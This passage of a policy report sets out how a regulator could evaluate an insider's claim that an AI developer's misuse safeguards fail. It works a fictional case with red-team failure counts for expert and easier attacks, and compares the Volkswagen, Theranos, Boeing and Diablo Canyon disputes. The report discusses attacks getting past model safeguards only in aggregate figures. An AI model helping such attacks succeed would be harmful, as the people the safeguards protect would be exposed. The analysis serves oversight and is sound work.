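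| Why the earlier test gave 40 failures | The filters were off | The filters were on | Running the 500 requests on the archived version both ways. About 40 failures only with the filters off would persuade the insider's expert; about 40 with them on would persuade the company's |
| Whether six incomplete answers to expert requests count as failures | No, nobody could use them | Yes, a skilled person could finish them | A trial in which specialists attempt a harmless equivalent of each task, with and without the incomplete answer |

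The regulator can use the statement to choose which work to fund. At an expert share of 4 percent, the overall failure rate would be about 0.6 percent, and at 15 percent it would be about 1.4 percent, so the regulator could use the usage sample to determine whether the company kept its promise. The sample must include conversations that the filters let through, because attacks that succeeded unnoticed would not appear in the company's own alerts. It must also be large, because if reviewers found 50 expert attacks among 1,000 serious attempts, the uncertainty interval would run from about 4 to 7 percent, which would not clearly put the share below 6 percent.

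Excluding the six incomplete answers lowers the failure rate for expert requests from 8.1 to 5.2 percent. The overall rate would then be almost exactly 1 percent, even if experts made 15 percent of attempts, as the insider's expert claims.

The experts should not try to agree on what the company's promise means or whether 1 percent is low enough. They can help the regulator judge whether 1 percent is low enough by describing the consequences. For example, if users made 20,000 serious attempts a year, 1 percent would mean 200 successes, and the experts could say what an attacker could do with each kind of success. If an expert cannot name any observation that would change their mind on a disputed fact, the statement should record that, and the regulator should rely less on that opinion.

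## How similar disputes were settled in other industries

No regulator has yet published a final ruling on an insider's claim that an AI model's safeguards are inadequate, but regulators of cars, blood tests, aircraft and nuclear plants have handled comparable disputes. This section follows four of those disputes from accusation to outcome. Only the Theranos and Boeing 787 disputes began with company employees. University engineers discovered Volkswagen's excess pollution, and the dissenter at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant worked for the regulator.

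### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Some European diesel cars passed laboratory tests but polluted far more on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, wanted to test the American versions. These had to meet stricter limits, and the ICCT expected them to be cleaner. Engineers at West Virginia University were first contacted about the project in November 2012, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). They proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000. Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the team, says "serendipity played a major role" in what followed.

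For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted portable instruments to a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5 and drove them around California. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, and the other emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The BMW mostly stayed within the limit, so diesel engines in general and California's hills were unlikely to be the cause. Two of the three cars were also tested in the state's own laboratory (ICCT, *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S*), and the Volkswagens passed there.

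Volkswagen blamed its cars' high emissions on technical faults and unusual driving conditions. In December 2014 it recalled about 500,000 cars for a software update. California's engineers tested updated cars and found little improvement, so they drove one part of the standard laboratory cycle over and over. Emissions kept rising as the test went on, and none of Volkswagen's explanations fitted the results.

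The regulators could also withhold the approval that Volkswagen needed to sell its cars. Every new car sold in the United States must have a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and the EPA and California would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company explained the emissions. On 3 September 2015, sixteen months after the university's report, Volkswagen admitted that it had installed a "defeat device". The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* describes software that detected an official test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. The device affected about 482,000 American cars, according to Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing*.

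A Volkswagen employee told California officials about the cheating on 19 August 2015, against supervisors' instructions, according to the facts the company accepted when it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017. The road tests had already shown that the cars polluted too much, but not that Volkswagen had planned it.

At first, regulators had no routine on-road test. The EPA tested only a few dozen cars a year, and neither those tests nor the industry's checks of cars in use had revealed the problem. Regulators got an answer much faster once they knew what to look for. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* records that the agency announced screening for defeat devices on 25 September and accused Volkswagen of using them in some of its larger diesels on 2 November. Volkswagen at first denied this, but seventeen days after the accusation its officials told the agency that the problem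 extended to all its 3.0-litre diesels from model year 2009 onwards, according to EPA's *All 3.0-Liter Diesel Engine Vehicles Affected* (2015).

### Theranos's blood tests

Theranos, a Californian company led by Elizabeth Holmes, said it could run many blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip. Two employees, Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, saw its machine, the Edison, repeatedly fail quality checks. They also objected to how Theranos handled proficiency tests, in which an outside body sends a laboratory samples to check its accuracy. A laboratory must test these samples the same way it tests patients' blood, but Theranos reported results from other manufacturers' machines while using the Edison for some patients.

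In March 2014 Shultz used a false name to describe this practice to New York State's health department. An official replied that it would break the rules. No federal inspection followed for eighteen months. In September 2015 Cheung, who had left the company, wrote to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that certifies clinical laboratories. Inspectors arrived within days. *The Wall Street Journal* published its first article on the problems that October. Theranos then dismissed the allegations as "baseless assertions by inexperienced and disgruntled former employees".

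The inspectors relied heavily on the company's own records. Theranos had already stopped using the Edison for patients, so a new test of the current service could have missed the problem. But the old quality-control results were still on file, and they showed that the machines had failed 29 percent of their checks in October 2014. The most serious finding was about a blood-clotting test that doctors use to set doses of blood thinners. In January 2016 the agency told Theranos that its practices posed "immediate jeopardy to patient health and safety". Theranos later voided two years of Edison results, and in July the agency revoked the laboratory's certificate and banned Holmes from running a laboratory for two years.

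An inspector had visited the same laboratory in December 2013 and found only minor problems. According to *Bad Blood* (2018), by the *Journal* reporter John Carreyrou, the inspector saw the room with the commercial machines but not the one downstairs with the Edisons. The authorities already had the power to inspect, but no one had told them which room and which records to ask for. No one had checked the tests before Theranos sold them either, because the Food and Drug Administration generally did not require approval for tests that a laboratory designed and used itself.

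In July 2015 researchers from Mount Sinai, a New York hospital and medical school, independently measured Theranos's accuracy by sending 60 healthy adults to Theranos and two large competitors for the same 22 tests. Theranos reported results outside the normal range 1.6 times as often as the others. The study appeared in March 2016, two months after the agency's warning, so it supported a conclusion officials had already reached from the records.

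The inspection did not settle whether Holmes had been honest. In 2022 a jury convicted her of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients, even though many patients had received unreliable results.

### Gaps in the Boeing 787

Boeing assembles the body of the 787 from large carbon-composite sections. Its specification allows gaps of up to 0.005 inch between sections, and workers must fill larger gaps with thin pieces called shims. A lawyer for Sam Salehpour, a quality engineer at Boeing, complained to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on 19 January 2024, according to a letter from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024).

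Three months later, Salehpour (2024) told the Senate in *Written Testimony of Sam Salehpour* that Boeing was pulling parts together with about 165 times the recommended force. He said Boeing's own data on 28 aircraft showed that up to 98.7 percent of oversize gaps at major joins had no shims, and he testified that the joins could eventually fail without warning. He had begun raising the problem inside Boeing in April 2021. By his account, managers cancelled his meetings and moved him to another aircraft programme.

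Boeing accepts that nearly 1,000 of the 787s in service have such gaps. FlightGlobal reports that Boeing considers them a failure to meet a conservative specification rather than a danger. According to The Chronicle's *Boeing says no 787 safety risk after whistleblower raises troubling claims*, the company put a test aircraft with the same kind of gaps through 165,000 simulated flights without structural damage. Boeing engineers also deliberately damaged a section of fuselage and applied loads to it 40,000 times, and the damage did not grow.

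These tests are good evidence that the gaps alone are harmless, but weaker evidence about the force. Salehpour says that Boeing began taking shortcuts in late 2020, about ten years after the simulated flights started, and that nobody could show him a test of the force Boeing was using. Boeing replied that it built the test aircraft the same way as the first 980 787s, according to AirlineRatings' *Boeing Hits Back At Whistleblower Claims*. Assembly records could show whether Boeing used that force on the test aircraft.

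The service record is also less reassuring than it looks, because the inspected aircraft had typically made too few flights to test Salehpour's claim. Fortune (2024) reports that inspections of 671 six-year-old aircraft and eight twelve-year-old aircraft found no fatigue in the composite skin, though some metal parts had cracked. Salehpour cites an internal Boeing presentation estimating that excessive force and poor shimming could cut an aircraft's life from 53,400 flights to 11,800. At about 600 flights a year, the average 787 would take nearly twenty years to reach even the lower figure, and the twelve-year-old aircraft would typically have made about 7,200 flights. Boeing says its busiest 787 has made about 16,500, which is better evidence for the company but comes from only one aircraft.

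The two sides also quote figures that sound contradictory. Boeing's Steve Chisholm said Salehpour had the result backwards, because close to 99 percent of the holes the company measured met the limit. Chisholm's figure covered all the measured holes, while Salehpour's 98.7 percent referred only to gaps that were too large. If 1 percent of holes had oversize gaps and almost none of those had shims, both percentages would be right.

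The raw counts are harder to reconcile. Boeing said it checked about 10,000 fasteners on each aircraft, and The Chronicle puts the number of aircraft at 26. That makes about 260,000 holes, and one percent of them would be 2,600, but Salehpour spoke of nearly 8,000 unshimmed gaps at just two joins. The sides may have counted gaps differently or used measurements from different dates. An investigator with the original data could check this fairly quickly.

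The FAA had not published its report on Salehpour's concerns by early December 2026. His lawyer, Debra Katz, says an FAA investigator told her in December 2024 that the report was finished, and that she understood from the investigator's comments that the agency had substantiated many of the concerns. Her impression is poor evidence of what the report contains. AirlineGeeks' *Lawyer Calls on FAA to Release Report on Boeing 787* describes her demand for its release in June 2025, just after an Air India 787 crashed. The crash does not support Salehpour's theory, since the preliminary Indian report described both engines losing fuel, not a structural failure.

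The FAA has since found dangerous gaps elsewhere on the 787. In December 2025 its *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025) ordered inspections of the forward pressure bulkhead, a wall near the nose, on 135 American aircraft. It cited "excessive gaps and pull-up", meaning the parts had to be pulled together, and warned of fatigue cracks. In August 2026 *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2026) ordered repeated inspections where the wings meet the body on 17 aircraft, for much the same reason.

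Neither order covers the joins that Salehpour named, and ch-aviation treats his allegations as a separate matter. But the orders make his general concern more plausible, because the FAA now accepts that oversize gaps and high forces can cause dangerous cracks in parts of this aircraft. Boeing says it discovered the outdated measuring method behind the wing problem in 2019 and corrected production. It issued guidance to airlines in August 2025, and the FAA's order followed a year later.

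The FAA lacked measurements of its own. Boeing collected the data and says the agency audited the collection. In October 2024, the DOT Office of Inspector General (2024) published an audit of how the FAA oversaw 737 and 787 production. *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures*, from the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, reports that the audit found weaknesses that limited the agency's ability to identify and resolve problems.

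Advance warning of audits is part of the difficulty. The FAA typically gives Boeing one or two weeks' notice, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *New Details of Boeing's Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024). The agency says this ensures the right people and documents are available. After a panel blew out of a 737 in January 2024, the FAA gave about 48 hours' notice, sent some 35 people over six weeks, and alleged 97 breaches by Boeing. That audit covered a different aircraft and was much larger, so the shorter notice may not explain the result.

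### An inspector's dissent at Diablo Canyon

Michael Peck was the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. He had regular access to the plant and its records, and the operator, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), could not dismiss him. He disputed his own agency's interpretation of the plant's licence.

The licence included more than one design earthquake. One involved shaking of 0.4 g, or 40 percent of the acceleration of gravity. Another, the Hosgri earthquake, reached 0.75 g. PG&E and the regulator had added it in the 1970s after geologists found a large fault offshore. In 2008 scientists identified another fault, the Shoreline, very close to the plant. In 2011 PG&E reported that this fault and two others nearby could produce shaking of roughly 0.6 to 0.7 g.

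Peck argued that these figures exceeded the 0.4 g earthquake, which he considered the licence's main safety standard. He thought PG&E had to show that essential equipment met that standard under the stronger shaking, or get its licence changed, and that the reactors should not run in the meantime. Peck's managers and PG&E replied that the plant could already withstand the Hosgri earthquake, and that this was stronger than anything expected from the newly studied faults. Peck objected that the Hosgri analysis used more lenient assumptions about how structures and equipment respond, so comparing 0.6 or 0.7 g with Hosgri's 0.75 g was misleading.

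After objecting to an inspection report in 2012, he filed a differing professional opinion in July 2013. This procedure lets any Commission employee challenge an agency position in writing. A manager appoints a small panel, and the employee can suggest candidates for one of the seats. The panel agrees with the employee on a statement of the issues, reviews the evidence and advises a senior official, who makes the decision. The employee can appeal to the agency's top career official and ask for the file to be made public.

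The panel rejected Peck's view, concluding that the licence allowed the comparison with the Hosgri earthquake and that the new faults posed no immediate danger. The official in charge accepted this in May 2014, and Peck lost his appeal that September, fourteen months after filing his dissent. The Associated Press had reported on the dissent two weeks earlier, and the Commission released the file with Peck's agreement.

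Both sides used the same shaking estimates, but the regulator lacked a clear, agreed rule for judging new earthquake evidence under an old licence. Peck got a careful hearing and written reasons, which is more than most insiders get. But the people who judged his dissent worked for an agency that had already publicly taken the opposite position. An outside member on the panel would have made the result easier to trust. PG&E later did a new study of the plant's earthquake risk as part of the reviews that followed the Fukushima disaster, and in 2019 the Commission's staff concluded that no further action was needed. That conclusion supports the panel's judgment about safety, though not necessarily its reading of the licence.

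### When outside measurement decides a dispute

| Dispute | Evidence that mattered most | Who produced it | Time to a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Tests on the road and in a modified laboratory cycle | A university and California | 16 months from the university's report |
| Theranos | Old quality-control records | The company, which had to show them to inspectors | 22 months from Shultz's complaint, 4 from Cheung's |
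| Boeing 787 | Fatigue tests and gap measurements | Boeing, with some FAA oversight | No published finding after nearly three years |
| Diablo Canyon | Earthquake estimates and the wording of the licence | PG&E and the regulator | 14 months from the formal dissent |

When a harm is frequent and easy to observe, a regulator can rely less on testimony and measure the product somewhere the company cannot interfere. This worked well in the Volkswagen case because anyone with the right instruments could measure the exhaust, and a single drive produced plenty of data. An AI model's failure rate for ordinary misuse is similarly easy to measure.

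Theranos fits the rule less well. The company had produced the decisive measurements itself, when it had no reason to expect an inspector to read them. Its control over the tests mattered less than its inability to keep the results from officials. Testimony also mattered more than at Volkswagen, because it helped inspectors find records that an earlier inspector had missed. The dispute over the omitted test in the worked case is similar, because it depends more on the fictional company's files than on any new test.

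Nobody could test the competing claims about Diablo Canyon by causing an earthquake, and a better estimate of the shaking would not have settled what the licence meant. Claims about very rare AI disasters are similarly hard to test, and better measurements would not settle a dispute over the wording of a safety framework. The claims in Boeing's case could be partly tested. Independent engineers could measure the gaps and the force in weeks, but fatigue may take decades to appear in service, so they would still depend on simulated flights and calculations to assess it.

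Regulators also need the power to act on test results. Volkswagen disputed the road results for more than a year and confessed when it risked having no new diesels to sell. Theranos needed a certificate to run its laboratory. The FAA has used similar power over Boeing's 787. Deliveries stopped for nearly a year in 2021 and 2022, and the agency withdrew Boeing's authority to certify its own 787s. American AI regulators have no approval to withhold, so a company can dispute an independent test and continue selling the model unless a court intervenes.

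### How far the comparison with AI goes

These four cases were chosen with hindsight, so they cannot show how often insiders are right or which evidence usually settles a dispute. Volkswagen and Theranos became famous largely because the accusations were true. A complaint gets little attention when an inspector checks it and finds nothing wrong. Diablo Canyon partly corrects for this bias, but it too became widely known only because a news agency obtained the dissent. The same bias affects Beri and Baker's finding that continuing wrongdoing typically lasted about three years in the 19 cases with a known end date. A problem that someone quietly reported and fixed within a month would be unlikely to appear on their lists.

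AI models also change much faster than cars. Volkswagen sold cars with the same kind of cheating software for about seven model years, so engineers who became suspicious could still find cars to test. A regulator that took sixteen months over an AI model could still decide whether the company had lied, but its finding about the safeguards would apply to a product few people still used.

AI developers also usually keep more control over their products after release than carmakers do. The university tested cars that Volkswagen had already sold and could not alter without a recall. Most leading AI models run on the developer's own servers, where the company can change a safeguard overnight for every user, including the evaluator. Only models with downloadable weights resemble a privately owned car, and the download does not include the filters that the developer runs around its own service.

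## Deciding while doubt remains

A regulator is rarely certain by the end of an inquiry, but it can do more than fine the company or drop the case. It can require the company to correct a misleading statement, order another test, or limit one risky use of a model while the regulator gathers more evidence. These steps require different amounts of proof, and few regulators have the power to take all of them.

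### Possible outcomes and the law behind them

| Outcome | Proof it should need | European Commission | California Attorney General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the file | No remaining line of inquiry is likely to show a breach | Closes by decision and can reopen | Does not sue, or drops the suit |
| Correct a statement | The statement is more likely than not misleading | Can request corrections to documents the AI Act requires | Asks a court for an order |
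| Order more testing | A specific doubt that a test could resolve | Can evaluate the model itself | Asks a court, or negotiates a settlement |
| Restrict use for a time | A risk of harm that outweighs the cost of a mistake | Interim measure | Preliminary injunction |
| Require new safeguards | The risk is more likely than not unreasonable | Can request them after an evaluation | Asks a court for a lasting order |
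| Fine | A breach, more likely than not, and any fault the law requires | Up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million | Up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, or $2,500 under general law |

The EU's main powers are in two articles of the AI Act. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may ask a provider to meet basic duties such as documentation, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *Article 101* allows fines for a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with such a request. The official text of 27 July 2026, which includes the Digital Omnibus amendments, marks no changes in either article.

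The Commission may request new safeguards only if its own evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Even convincing documents from an insider would not be enough. The Commission had not publicly used its evaluation power by early December, so it probably could not yet request safeguards from OpenAI or Anthropic. Oddly, the clause on restricting or recalling a model requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate, and does not mention an evaluation.

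The AI Office prefers to talk first. It calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" in the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, and may use its formal powers if talking is not enough. If a provider offers during a formal dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and end the matter. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases", according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. By early December the Commission had sent only requests for information, but formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

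The European Commission can also issue an interim measure, a temporary order made before the dispute is decided. Such an order can keep a model off the market. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows this before formal proceedings open if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of a breach, meaning the evidence indicates a breach unless the company can rebut it.

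A company might argue that the Commission has given itself a power the Act does not contain. Article 101 requires the Commission to write procedures for cases that may end in a fine, and neither that article nor Article 93 mentions interim measures. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model. The first company to receive such an order will probably take the question to court.

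SB 53 provides much weaker remedies. Its penalty section, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026), lets the Attorney General sue for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. It has no provision for withdrawing a model or strengthening a safeguard. OpenAI asked for a stronger Act in late August, about a week before the legislature finished passing bills for the year. Ordinary bills from that session take effect in January, so the $1 million cap should apply to anything a company did in 2026.

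Two laws from the same session, AB 1405 and SB 813, create a state-recognised system of AI auditing that includes independent verification organisations, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). A settlement could require a company to hire one of these organisations and send the resulting reports to the state.

The Attorney General has to rely mainly on general law to change what a company does, as Rob Bonta has against OpenAI. He could ask for a preliminary injunction before trial. *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), a California Supreme Court decision, made these easier to get for public authorities enforcing a law that provides for injunctions. If the authority shows that it will probably win, the court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. If the defendant shows that it would suffer grave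 or irreparable harm, the court must compare the two harms. A 30 percent chance that a model is unsafe might justify a temporary restriction when expected harms are compared, but still not be enough for a California judge to order one.

Fines under general law depend on how a court counts violations. California courts found that Johnson & Johnson had misled doctors and patients about pelvic mesh implants, and they counted each piece of marketing material as a violation. After a 2022 appeal, the company owed about $302 million, or $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations. A judge could count a misleading system card as one violation or as a separate violation for each Californian who read it.

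### An interim measure at 40 percent

Suppose that, before the independent test in the worked case, the regulator puts the chance that the released model's safeguards are inadequate at 0.4. This is lower than the 0.74 chance it gave that the company ran a test on the released version, got a bad result and left it out. The safeguards could be adequate despite such a result, because the testers might have switched off the filters or expert attacks might be rare. A 0.4 chance is above the 0.2 threshold for a temporary measure but too low for a penalty.

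The regulator must still choose which measure to impose. Suppose an unsafe model would do 5 units of harm, and withdrawing it would cost 1 unit whether or not it is safe. (These figures give the 0.2 threshold.) An extra filter on the most dangerous types of request would cost only 0.2 units but prevent 70 percent of the harm. If *p* is the probability that the safeguards are inadequate, the expected gains over doing nothing are

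withdrawal: 5*p* − 1

extra filter: 3.5*p* − 0.2

| Probability that the safeguards are inadequate | Gain from withdrawal | Gain from the extra filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

At 0.4, the filter is the better choice, and it would still be worthwhile even if the regulator had greatly overestimated the danger. Withdrawal becomes better above about 0.53. The regulator therefore orders the filter for 30 days. The order lapses unless the regulator renews it and gives reasons, and the company may propose an equally effective alternative.

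In the test, the released model fails 17 of 210 expert requests, so the probability that the safeguards are inadequate is now well above 0.53. Withdrawal would seem better if the extra filter prevented only 70 percent of the harm, as assumed so far. But when the evaluator tries 200 new expert requests with the filter on, only 2 get through. The filter cuts the expert failure rate from 8.1 to 1 percent, so it seems to prevent nearly 90 percent of the harm. On those figures, the filter is better than withdrawal at every probability, and the regulator renews the order.

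### The written decision

A good decision makes a separate finding on each of the five questions, names the evidence for it, states how confident the regulator is, and says what would reopen the case. It should also describe the account it rejects as fairly as that side would, and then explain what counts against it. The findings in the worked case might look like this:

| Question | Finding | Confidence | What would reopen it |
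|---|---|---|---|
| What happened? | The company ran a test that gave 40 failures in 500 and left it out of the system card | 94 percent | Original results with a different count |
| What did the tests measure? | The earlier test used an older version with the filters on. The published test used mostly easier requests | 90 percent | A settings file showing the filters off |
| What does the promise mean? | The limit of 1 percent covers the average of all serious attempts, and the company kept it | 80 percent | A new usage sample with far more expert attacks |
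| Are the safeguards good enough? | They are inadequate against expert attackers without the extra filter | 90 percent | Evidence that the successful answers were useless to attackers |
| Did the company speak honestly? | The system card was misleading through carelessness. Deliberate concealment is not proved | 80 percent | A message showing why the company left the test out |

The finding on what happened rests on the server log and a second tester who saw the results herself. She also recorded the model version in her notes that week, and an archived copy of that version differs from the released model. The company was therefore right that it had retrained the model after the test. The regulator had begun to infer from the missing training records that it had not, and should admit in its decision that this inference was wrong.

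The company also said that the filters had been off. The evaluator reran the original 500 requests on the archived version and got 38 failures with the filters on and 90 with them off. The result of 40 failures is consistent with the filters having been on, so the regulator rejects the company's explanation.

The company wins the dispute over its promise. Planning documents from before the dispute show the limit calculated as an average over all attempts. Reviewers then read a random sample of 2,000 serious attempts by real users, including successful ones, and found that experts had made 84 of them, or 4.2 percent. This is below the 6 percent that the insider's expert had agreed would be persuasive.

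One weakness remained. The independent test had produced a single failure in 390 easier requests, which make up nearly all real attempts. If their true failure rate were 0.7 percent, the average would exceed the limit, and yet a test of that size would give no more than one failure about a quarter of the time. The regulator therefore ordered another 1,000 easier requests, a number it fixed beforehand, and 2 got through. Together the two tests give 3 failures in 1,390, or 0.22 percent. The estimated average is then

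0.042 × 8.1 percent + 0.958 × 0.22 percent ≈ 0.55 percent

Even if the true failure rate for expert attacks were 13 percent, the top of its range, the average would be about 0.75 percent, so the regulator cannot penalise the company for breaking this promise.

Keeping the promise does not make the safeguards good enough. If users make 20,000 serious attempts a year, experts make about 840 of them, and about 68 succeed. The regulator considers this risk unreasonable because an inexpensive filter prevents most of these successes. It would reach the same conclusion if the count left out the six incomplete answers the experts still disagree about, which would lower the estimate to about 44 successes a year. The regulator should say in its decision that this is a judgment about acceptable risk, so that a reader who accepts every measurement can still disagree with it.

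The insider said that a manager hid the bad result. An email shows that the manager received it before approving the system card. She says she believed that retraining had fixed the weakness, and the company had retrained the model. But nobody reran the 500 requests to check, and the card did not mention that expert attacks succeeded far more often than the average. The regulator finds carelessness and rejects the claim of deliberate concealment.

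It orders the company to correct the card within seven days, giving separate results for expert and easier requests. The company must keep the extra filter until it shows, in a fresh test with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than 2 percent of expert attacks succeed. The company may choose how to meet that target.

Whether the company also pays a fine depends on the law. If the requests concerned catastrophic risk, its failure to rerun them would weaken its claim to SB 53's exemption for reasonable, good-faith statements. Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows fines for negligent as well as intentional breaches, but the Commission would first have to identify a duty in the Act that the company had breached through the card.

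The company and the insider both need to know when a decision is final. The EU's implementing regulation gives sensible grounds for reopening a closed case, which other regulators could copy: the company broke a binding commitment, the measures did not work, the decision relied on incomplete or misleading information, or the risk changed significantly. New arguments about old evidence should not be enough to reopen a case.

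### What the regulator can publish

Removing an insider's name from a decision may not protect them. If only three people opened a results file on a certain afternoon, a decision that mentions the file and the date narrows the company's search to those three. The regulator should base its published findings on the company's own records wherever it can, even if the insider told it where to look. It can also disguise the source by demanding an index of all misuse tests from a quarter before asking for the relevant test.

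The California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts protected employees' reports from public records requests, along with incident reports and companies' assessments of risk from internal use. A journalist or rival therefore cannot obtain an insider's report through such a request, though the company can still seek it during a lawsuit.

A company also has a right to answer the evidence against it. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), an aeronautical engineer had lost his security clearance and his job because of statements by informants he could not question. The US Supreme Court held that the government could not revoke a clearance this way without clear authority from Congress or the president. If the insider must stay anonymous, the regulator should give the company the substance of the accusation and avoid any finding that depends on the insider's word alone.

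Under the EU's rules on access to the file, a company receives the documents mentioned in the preliminary findings, with confidential parts removed. A few named outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file but may not pass its contents to the company. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document even from them. An insider's identity could still leak through one careless conversation, so investigators should keep names out of the shared file from the start.

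The regulator should publish less detail about weaknesses in a safeguard, because a detailed decision could help attackers. It can publish the number of attempts and failures, the broad type of request and the version tested, and put the successful attacks in a confidential annex for the company and any reviewing court. It should also publish a hash of the annex so that any later change can be detected. Once the company has fixed the weakness, or after a set period such as 90 days, the regulator can reconsider what to release. Instructions for causing serious harm should stay secret permanently.

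Companies will ask for more redactions than they need. The European Commission can require a company to justify each one and supply a short public description of what is missing. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. SB 53 requires developers to describe and justify what they redact from published safety documents, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and to keep the unredacted versions for five years.

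### What American courts will check

A US federal agency must explain how it got from the evidence to its decision. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the highway safety agency had acted arbitrarily in dropping a rule that required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Carmakers had planned to fit mostly automatic belts that people could detach, and the agency doubted that these would save many lives, but it had not considered requiring airbags alone. The Court added that an agency cannot justify a decision merely by citing "substantial uncertainty". A court could likewise overturn an AI regulator's order to withdraw a model if the regulator had not considered a narrower remedy, such as a filter.

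Courts defer much more to an agency's scientific predictions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would release nothing harmful. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld that instruction, partly because the Commission had considered and disclosed the uncertainties. An AI agency's forecast of how many expert attacks will succeed next year would probably get similar deference if the agency explained its assumptions and their limits.

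Courts no longer give agencies such deference on what a statute means. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled a forty-year-old doctrine under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Judges may still find an agency's reading persuasive, and Congress can leave a term for the agency to define. If Congress banned models that pose an "unreasonable risk" without defining the phrase, a judge would decide what it means but would still defer to the agency's finding that 17 of 210 expert attacks succeeded. The agency should therefore keep its measurements separate from its legal interpretation, so that a mistake about the law does not also invalidate its factual findings.

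The Securities and Exchange Commission fined hedge fund manager George Jarkesy and his firm $300,000 for fraud after a hearing before its own judge. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held six to three that they had a right to a jury because the claim resembled a traditional fraud suit and the fine was meant to punish. A federal AI agency would therefore probably have to go to court to fine a company for a deceptive system card. It would have a better chance of being allowed to use its own hearings to order the company to correct the card or repair a safeguard.

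That ruling does not bind California's courts, because the federal right to a civil jury does not apply to the states. In *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020), the California Supreme Court held that defendants have no right to a jury under the state's unfair competition and false advertising laws, even when the government seeks penalties. The judge in the OpenAI case can therefore decide the unfair competition claim without a jury, and will find the facts instead of reviewing an agency's findings.

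In Europe, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine under Article 101, so a company that appeals risks paying more.

### Deciding before the company replaces the model

A regulator that takes a year to decide may order a repair to a product that nobody uses any longer. It can avoid much of this risk by setting a timetable at the start and ruling on safeguards before penalties.

| Day | Step in an urgent case |
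|---|---|
| 1 | Order the company to preserve evidence |
| 5 | Receive the index of tests and decide on an interim measure |
| 30 | Finish the independent test |
| 40 | Receive the experts' joint statement |
| 45 | Send preliminary findings to the company |
| 66 | Receive the company's reply |
| 80 | Rule on the safeguards |

The timetable is tight but possible, since SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra took under three weeks. The company has 21 days to reply, which is the minimum under the EU's regulation. That regulation also limits the reply to 50 pages plus evidence and lets the Commission ignore anything that arrives late. If the company misses a deadline without good reason, the regulator should decide on the existing evidence. If the regulator is late, the interim measure should lapse unless a senior official renews it and publishes the reasons.

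Regulators can wait to decide whether a company was honest and whether to fine it, because replacing a model does not change what the company said about it. The Commission has five years after the conduct ends to impose a fine. Each step in its investigation restarts this period, but the total normally cannot exceed ten years.

Findings should also apply to a model's successor. Suppose the company in the worked case replaces its model on day 60. The order should cover any model it offers with substantially the same safeguards, until the company shows that it has fixed the weakness. It can show this by passing a new test against expert attacks. The test would take days, so the company loses little if it has fixed the problem.

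The EU's Code of Practice already lets companies carry good safety results over to a new model, since it excuses a "similarly safe or safer" model from outside evaluation. Regulators should therefore carry bad results over as well.

American law has long allowed orders that cover more than one product. In 1959, Colgate-Palmolive advertised a shaving cream with a film that appeared to show the cream softening sandpaper enough to shave, but the "sandpaper" was plexiglass covered in sand. In *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive* (1965), the Supreme Court upheld an order against using such undisclosed mock-ups to prove claims about any product. The Federal Trade Commission could similarly bar an AI company from publishing a failure rate for any model without describing the mix of requests used to measure it. Such an order needs precise wording, because the company must be able to tell in advance whether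 a new model is covered.

### Tactical complaints and capture

A rival or an angry former employee could time a complaint to spoil a launch or a share sale. Interim measures seem to make this easy. If a specific accusation alone justifies putting the chance that a model is unsafe at 30 percent, and the regulator may restrict the model at 20 percent, anyone who can write a plausible letter can trigger a restriction.

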